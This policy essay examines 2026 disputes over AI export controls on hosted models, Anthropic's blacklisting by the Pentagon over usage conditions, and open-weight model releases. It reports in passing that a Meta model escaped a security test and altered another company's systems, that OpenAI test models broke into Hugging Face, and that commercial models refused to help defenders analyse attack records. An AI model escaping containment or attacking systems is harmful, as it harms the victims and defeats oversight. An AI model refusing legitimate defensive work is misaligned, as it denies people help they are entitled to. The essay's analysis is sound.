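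The more basic objection is that a customer who types a question and reads the answer may not have received any "technology". BIS took this view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026. It held that remote use of a program was not an export, provided the supplier transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to foreign remote access. The bill suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

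Rozenshtein separates three things the department might have been trying to control:

- *The weights.* They are the clearest case of technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would affect only foreign employees who work with them, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw.
- *Dangerous answers.* Working instructions for a cyberattack might count as information needed to use a controlled item. This could justify blocking those answers, but not blocking a foreign user who wants help with a tax return.
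- *All use of the model.* The letter covered this, and it is the hardest of the three to call an export.

The department could also argue that access amounts to release because a determined customer can distil the model. A good reply in the Harvard Law Review is that the regulations don't treat giving someone object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. It would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

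The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published material, because Fable was widely available. This argument seems weaker. The public could pay to use Fable, but Anthropic had not published its weights or code, and the essay's own main argument is that users never receive them.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, on which it had built its product. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and that a model's answers are "informational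 materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. No court appears to have ruled on whether hosted access is an export, so BIS could again argue that it is.

### Power over the company and over its users

For hosted models, the June case weakens the claim that governments usually act too late to overrule a company. Officials acted three days after the release, and Anthropic complied within hours, although it disagreed with the order, whose legal basis was doubtful. It had good reason to comply before disputing the order, since a wilful violation of the act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. The government also got promises about future models in return for lifting the order, which a court might have struck down.

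Officials could not have shut down a model whose weights were already public, so a government that wants that power has a reason to prefer hosted access. Foreign customers may prefer open weights for the same reason. After the shutdown, some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and said the European Union should secure its own AI. If European governments respond by moving to open-weight models, the United States will be less able to cut off their access in the future.

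The order was also aimed at a single company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, used the occasion to celebrate his earlier break with Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials were dealing with an unusual risk or punishing a company they disliked. Mayer Brown suggests a fairer method, in which BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and place them in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list that would apply to every developer. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process that Congress has set out in law.

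OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. At the government's request, it first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to offer new models to the government before release, though a company might well hesitate to refuse after what happened to Anthropic.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, and a payment card shows where they bank, but neither shows nationality. Sorting by internet address would misclassify a Canadian in Seattle or an American in Toronto. When the customer is a company, Anthropic may not know which employee is typing, and a reseller can hide the customer altogether, as the virologists' reseller did. Checking passports would work better, but Fable was available to hundreds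 of millions of people, and the order gave Anthropic no time to build such a system. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal checks on users' nationality.

The 26 June exemption avoided the problem by naming organisations. Anthropic could restore access for an approved power company, for example, without asking which of the company's engineers were foreign, because the exemption covered them all. That works for a powerful model with a few large customers, but it would work poorly for a product sold to the general public, because somebody would have to approve each new customer.

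### Stolen weights and distilled models

A thief who takes a model's weights gets the same capability as an authorised recipient, without the developer's conditions. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both seem to have begun with people who had permission to use the files. Insiders can also take the knowledge needed to build models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers, for the benefit of companies in China. Staff vetting, which the 2025 rule would have required at some foreign data centres, is therefore at least as relevant as defences against outside hackers.

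Distillation is harder to classify as theft than copying weights is, because the supplier willingly provides each answer and keeps the weights. Distillation usually breaks the supplier's terms of service, but the supplier may struggle to claim copyright in the answers because American copyright law requires a human author.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. Critics replied that American developers had also taken other people's work without permission. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

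Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A single account may look normal, so the supplier has to notice similar questions coming from thousands of accounts. The figures don't measure how much ability the Chinese companies gained. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, but that was still nearly three times the 52,000 examples Stanford used to make Alpaca. Alpaca learned to follow instructions from those examples but was far less capable than the best models of its time. The three companies also do a good deal of their own research, so it would be wrong to credit all their progress to Claude.

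The White House took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said the government would share what it knew with American companies. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. Sharing information could help a developer find accounts used for distillation that it had missed, but it would not remove capabilities from a model already trained.

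Export controls on access would have little effect on customers who evade a provider's own restrictions. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, and the accounts it complained about had been set up to get around that restriction. To comply with an order to exclude foreign nationals, Anthropic would have had to identify those same accounts or switch the model off for everyone.

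## AI companies that set conditions on military use

A company that knows who its customer is may still want to limit what the customer does with its model. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US armed forces on terms that ruled out two uses, and in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the company for refusing to drop those terms. Such terms let an army obtain a general model but are meant to stop it from turning the model into something more dangerous, such as part of a weapon that selects its own targets.

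### Four ways to restrict use

A usage restriction is a supplier's limit on what customers may do with its product. It can take four forms. A published policy lists the uses a company forbids to all customers. A contract term binds one customer and may be looser or stricter than the policy. A technical block makes the model, or software around it, reject certain requests. Finally, a company can refuse to sell to a customer or stop supplying one, as Microsoft did when it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit.

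A company loses most of the control that hosted access normally gives it when its model runs on a classified network, which outsiders cannot see into. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this loss of control for Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national-security customers. Anthropic handed over the model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested it before use. After that, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything.

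| Form | What the company can enforce on a classified network |
|---|---|
| Published policy | Nothing, unless the contract incorporates it |
| Contract term | A claim for breach or an end to supply, if the company learns of the breach |
| Technical block | Refusals trained into the weights still work; separate filters work only while someone runs them |
| Refusal to sell | No new versions or support, but the customer can keep running an installed copy |

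Refusals trained into a model stay with its weights wherever they are deployed, but they are crude. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. A model also receives only the request, so it may be unable to tell whether an analyst or an autonomous drone will use its answer to a question about vehicles in an image. Anthropic's two exclusions therefore depended on the Pentagon's willingness to honour a contract. The contract offered some protection, because military lawyers read contracts, but Anthropic had no way to check whether the Pentagon was complying.

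### How company policies changed

In January 2024, OpenAI removed its usage policy's blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses but continued to forbid customers from using its models to develop or use weapons. It said it wanted to allow work such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of the year, it had agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

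Google's restrictions dated from the 2018 dispute over Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", according to *When Deft Hands Are Needed* in Business Law Today. Google then published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it deleted the list of excluded uses. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but did not name any use it would refuse.

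Anthropic had relaxed its terms too. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. In a strategy issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The strategy also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the dispute.

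OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on 27 February, hours after the government broke with Anthropic. It let the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy required human control. After public criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve security-cleared staff. In an internal memo that later leaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

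Google reportedly signed its own classified agreement in April, allowing its AI to be used for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly said that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that Google had no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

These terms mention the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but they give the Pentagon more control over what the limits mean. If OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depends on department policy, the department can loosen it by changing the policy. Anthropic's exclusions would have stayed in force until Anthropic agreed to remove them. But OpenAI's arrangement might be easier to enforce, because a company that controls the safety software can block a request, which Anthropic could not do.

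### The break with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's terms had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials nevertheless gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two exclusions.

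Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. After the American raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in it. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

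On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the second implied that the Pentagon needed a product the first treated as too risky to use. Amodei refused on the 26th, having repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

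The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. His lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed that wider boycott. Anthropic received formal letters on 4 March. The same morning, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

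The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had invoked two procurement laws. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a separate suit, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. That case went to a federal trial court in San Francisco, along with the challenges to Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, defines risk more broadly. Challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit,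 a federal appeals court in Washington, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and both public orders on 26 March, finding that they looked like retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but did not rule on the merits.

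Lin gave her full decision on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. By then the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. It now argued that the company might secretly "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Lin wrote that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not a saboteur. She also noted that, after the designation, officials had discussed working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

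The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had said that it had no remote switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever.

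Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026). The law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she read it as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

| Question | Lin, August (section 3252) | D.C. Circuit majority, September (section 4713) |
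|---|---|---|
| Can openly restricting use make a supplier a risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it needed notice beforehand | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Did the Pentagon properly rule out milder measures? | No | Yes, it could choose a clean break |

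The difference between the statutes explains the first disagreement, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. That difference does not explain the disagreement over speech. The timing gives some support to Katsas's view, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. But Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which is hard to read as a complaint about the contract term alone.

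Henderson's reading of the 2018 law also seems better. Every developer trains its models to decline some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably designate any of them a "supply-chain risk". The label would then do little to distinguish one supplier from another.

Neither court decided whether the two excluded uses would be lawful, whether Claude could perform them safely, or whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to supply a model without its restrictions. The parties never disputed the Pentagon's freedom to buy elsewhere, which Anthropic expressly accepts in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

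On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its non-military dealings with defence contractors.

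### Who should decide what an army may do

The government's main argument is that authority over the armed forces belongs to the president, whom voters elect, and not to an unelected executive like Amodei. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a statement by the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". If each supplier attached its own moral conditions, a commander's options might depend on which company's software was installed.

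This is a good reason for a company not to direct military operations, but a much weaker reason to require it to sell its product for every lawful purpose. A manufacturer that declines to make landmines does not control the army, which can look for another manufacturer. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. OpenAI reached an agreement within hours, so Anthropic's refusal had little more effect on what the Pentagon could obtain than Google's withdrawal from Maven did. The refusal would have been a veto only if no other company could supply a comparable model.

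The argument about dependence is better. Forces that plan around a model need to know it will work, and Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Anthropic could not shut down an installed copy, but a model can refuse a request because of its training, and nobody can test every request in advance. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, a commander who needed an exception would also have had to call Anthropic and wait for an answer. These are real problems, but blacklisting one supplier does little to solve them. OpenAI's and Google's models can also refuse requests, and it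 is easier to plan around limits that a company states openly than around hidden ones.

Anthropic relied partly on its freedom to choose its contracts and to criticise the government. It also claimed to know its product's limits better than the buyer did. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, but the Pentagon knows more about combat and can run its own tests. The reliability argument would no longer hold if a better model passed those tests.

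Anthropic's objection to surveillance is mainly about the law, so it would still apply if models improved. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law offers little protection against uses the law does not cover. For example, American agencies can often buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. Millions of such records are too many for most analysts to study, but a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone.

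The gap is different for autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. Congress could settle both questions, and its decision would have a legitimacy that Anthropic's cannot. Until it does, someone else has to choose the limits, and under an "all lawful uses" clause that is the department that wants to use the model.

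### Two invented cases

In a hypothetical case, the army of a democracy at war uses a company's model to sort drone footage. The government now wants the model to choose targets without a human check. The country's law allows this, but the company refuses because in its tests the model mistook one in fifty ambulances for troop carriers.

The government can reasonably reply that human crews may make more mistakes than that, and that ministers answer to voters for the risks they accept. But ministers can weigh the risk properly only if the company tells them about the ambulances, and a company that expects to lose all its defence business if it objects has a reason to keep quiet. The government can respect the refusal, look for a better model and still decide how to fight the war.

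Suppose instead that the model makes no such mistakes, and the company's directors simply oppose the war. They can no longer appeal to special knowledge of the product, but they still seem entitled to decline a new contract, as anyone may decline to work for a cause they reject. Cutting off the footage-sorting software during a campaign, when soldiers rely on it, would be much harder to defend. A company that wants to keep its conditions should therefore state them before the sale and help with the transition if the customer leaves.

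In the other case, a company agrees to supply the interior ministry of a country without free elections. Criticising the ruler is a crime there, and the ministry wants to use a model to read private messages and list the critics. The ministry asks for permission to use the model for any lawful purpose, which would cover everything it plans because all of it is legal in that country.

This ministry cannot appeal to elected authority, because nobody elected the government. The clause is worthless as a safeguard when the customer writes the law and controls the courts. But critics cannot rely on freedom of contract either, since it protects the company's right to sell as much as its right to refuse. The objection to the sale is that innocent people will go to prison, and neither side in the American dispute needed an argument of that kind.

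The company's own government could forbid the sale, although the June 2026 order to Anthropic left it unclear whether American export law covers hosted access. Accepting that a government may forbid sales does not require accepting that it may compel them for every lawful purpose. If a transfer needs the consent of both the company and its government, either can stop a dangerous one. An army may then sometimes have to do without a tool it has good reason to want, and this drawback is greatest when only one company can supply the tool.

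## Open-source developers and the sites that host their models

A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has no direct dealings with most of its users and may never learn who they are, whereas a supplier that sells to an army can at least put conditions in the contract. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but researchers at Chinese military institutes built a chatbot on Llama.

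### Publishers, volunteers and hosts

The open-source community includes companies that publish model weights, volunteer projects, and platforms that host the work of both, although people often speak of it as a single supplier.

| | Does it have a customer? | Who decides? | What can it take back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that publishes weights | Only if it also sells hosted access or support | Its managers, before the release | Nothing already downloaded, but it can withhold the next version |
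| Volunteer project | No | Maintainers, but only for the official version | Nothing, though volunteers can refuse to help a user |
| Hosting platform | Yes, its account holders | Its staff, usually after someone has uploaded a file | Its own copy |

A company has nearly all of its control over a model before releasing the weights. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained test versions to misbehave to see what an attacker might do with the weights. A company can also delay the release. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after announcing the model.

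The maintainers of a volunteer project choose which changes go into the official version, but they cannot control anyone's private copy. If they deleted the project, other programmers could continue it from their own copies. Often there is no company for a government to license or fine.

A hosting platform has staff, accounts and a legal address, and it can affect who finds a model it did not make. *Responsibility follows control* points out that the platform decides what to display about a model's origin, which security checks to run on uploaded files and what access restrictions to offer. Whether any of these parties is to blame for later misuse is a separate question.

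### ChatBIT and ArduPilot

Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had described a model called ChatBIT in a paper that June. Two of their three institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They made ChatBIT by further training a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. They claimed it was about 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the army was using it.

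Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to make a military institute in Beijing delete its copy. Within days it announced that American government agencies and defence contractors could use Llama. It later extended the permission to several American allies, so the ban on military use then applied mainly to armies against which Meta could not enforce it.

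Llama probably gave the Chinese army nothing it would otherwise have lacked. Alibaba had released an open model of similar size, Qwen-14B, in September 2023, nine months before the ChatBIT paper. If Meta had never published Llama, the researchers could have started from Qwen. So although ChatBIT is good evidence that a licence does not restrain a determined army, it does little to show that publishing Llama changed what the army could do.

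ArduPilot is a free autopilot program for drones and other vehicles that hobbyists began in about 2007. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian airfields and hit long-range bombers. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, and American officials estimated about half as many. The drones reportedly ran ArduPilot, and Chris Anderson, one of its founders, recognised the software in footage of the attack.

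ArduPilot keeps an aircraft stable and can fly it along a set route. This would have helped pilots who were steering over Russia's mobile-phone network, where every command was delayed. ArduPilot does not recognise targets. Ukrainian officials said that separate AI software could guide a drone if the connection failed, so a weapons integrator still had to combine the autopilot with other parts.

The ArduPilot project asks its developers, in its code of conduct, not to knowingly help anyone turn vehicles that run its software into weapons. The code of conduct applies to volunteers, who can decline to answer a question about fitting a warhead, but not to users. ArduPilot's licence, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone run the program for any purpose and forbids distributors from adding restrictions. The maintainers could not easily change the licence, because hundreds of contributors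 hold the copyright in the parts they wrote.

A ban would probably have made little difference to Ukraine, which had its own drone engineers and could have used PX4, another free autopilot. Many people would also regret a ban, since Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion. But the rocket engineers in Yemen adapted an open-source autopilot too, and volunteers who publish code can't control which armies use it.

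### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches an open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counts the months between their releases. It matches the open model GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and with Opus 4.5 in simulated networks.

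The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest 18 suit a technically minded non-expert, and the hardest eight usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The main network has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on average than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at cyber tasks even when it was new. AISI regards this evidence as weaker because it has few such networks. The networks also lack active defenders, so success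 in one does not mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. A bigger uncertainty is that it matched them with closed models from February or earlier. Two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The gap will widen if open developers take longer to match these jumps. In a later test by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the latest closed models, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

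Open models can make up for some of this lag by being cheap. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude, although repetition will not help with a step the model cannot do at all. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this safeguard by asking again.

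### The 2026 argument over restriction

In the summer of 2026, some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association led a successful industry campaign against the idea.

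NVIDIA's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 initial signatories, all companies or other organisations. A later copy published by Microsoft (2026) has more than 200, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and GitHub also signed, but Anthropic is not on the list.

The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders nevertheless need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also compare open models to open-source software, where many people can look for flaws. That comparison holds only in part, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer can read and correct a faulty line of code. Outsiders can still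 test an open model thoroughly, which is an advantage.

The best evidence for the defenders' case came from Hugging Face. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. According to Commey, the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the records private. A single incident cannot show how often closed models refuse to help defenders. Providers could also create an emergency mode for organisations they have checked, as an alternative to open models.

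Some critics of open weights worry more about investment than attacks. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called open models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage companies from paying to develop better ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models. This dispute is mostly about economics, and resolving it would not settle whether a particular release is dangerous.

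The White House's voluntary review apparently leaves out open models. Outsiders could not check this because the government had still not published the review's framework in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but thinks they should undergo the same review. His best example is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and it would be odd if publishing them exempted that version from review.

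Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards already removed. The review would then measure what the public will actually receive, while the developer can still decide not to publish. This answers the common objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy's answer, that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by distilling or retraining them, is weaker. Distillation takes far more work than removing an open model's safeguards, and a company can close the account of a customer who retrains its model for harm.

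The American government also has its own reasons to favor open weights. A national-security memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing systems the agencies rely on. An agency that runs its own copy of a model already has much of that protection. Earlier, CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* found preliminary reasons to think a varied supply of open models would benefit the Defense Department.

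China's leaders have promoted open models more vocally. On 17 July President Xi Jinping urged other countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, according to the Atlantic Council. It also says the strongest open models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories. Three months later, Xi's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the highest-ranked models. The think tank CNAS called the draft a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open weights.

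China's draft export controls of 16 October would not cover hosted access or technology already in the public domain, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would still ban some exports, including the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence.

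The two governments' rules therefore differ in ways that would affect open developers. American export rules do not cover published material, whereas China's draft seems to require a licence, though a simpler one, before a developer publishes restricted technology for the first time. The American order of June 2026 covered hosted access, which China's draft would not cover. The consultation on the draft was due to end on 15 November.

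Restrictions by either government would affect many other countries. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and 23 of the 40 that disclose their approach build at least partly on an existing open model. Singapore's national programme uses Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government has published a model built on Qwen.

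Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that if the United States restricted its own open models, governments and universities abroad would turn to Chinese ones. Sharma (2026) warns in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that relying on Chinese models creates dependence too, because Chinese companies can give away the weights and sell the services around them. This dependence is looser than the kind hosted access creates. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, Singapore would keep the version of Qwen it has and lose only later ones.

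Such countries may have the fewest alternatives in cyber defence. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* notes that American companies give only a few hundred approved organisations access to their most capable cyber models, and that nobody choosing those organisations can know who will be attacked next. An open model may be the only realistic choice for a hospital or small ministry without that access.

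### Whom withholding delays

Both sides in this argument make claims about delay, and Commey's paper turns those claims into a mathematical model. The model includes sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or a criminal organisation, and scattered defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers. If a developer withholds an AI model, members of both groups try to get it or a substitute by stealing it, distilling it, buying access through a reseller or waiting for a competitor's release. The paper also includes opportunists, who would misuse an AI model only if it were easy to get.

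Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, λ. The chance that one of its members still has none after *t* years is then:

*chance of having no substitute = e^(−λt)*

In the baseline case, adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model at a rate (λ) of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so an adversary takes about 1.05 years on average and a defender 1.43. After one year, 39 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would still have no substitute. Releasing the model helps only those without a substitute, so if it is equally useful to both groups, release helps defenders more. Withholding it gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

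This does not prove that release is better. Opportunists have almost no other way to get the model, so they gain nearly its full benefit, and nobody can undo the release. Commey therefore compares four policies by their overall effect on welfare, first in the baseline case and then with 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline case (higher is better) | Combinations in which it is best |
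|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate public weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate public weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 32.3 percent of combinations with a wider range of assumptions, and in only 7.7 percent with a narrower range. It is best in 38.2 percent of the combinations in the highest quarter for opportunistic misuse, but in only 2.5 percent of those in the lowest quarter. Safeguards help in the model even though experts can remove them, because they deter some casual users.

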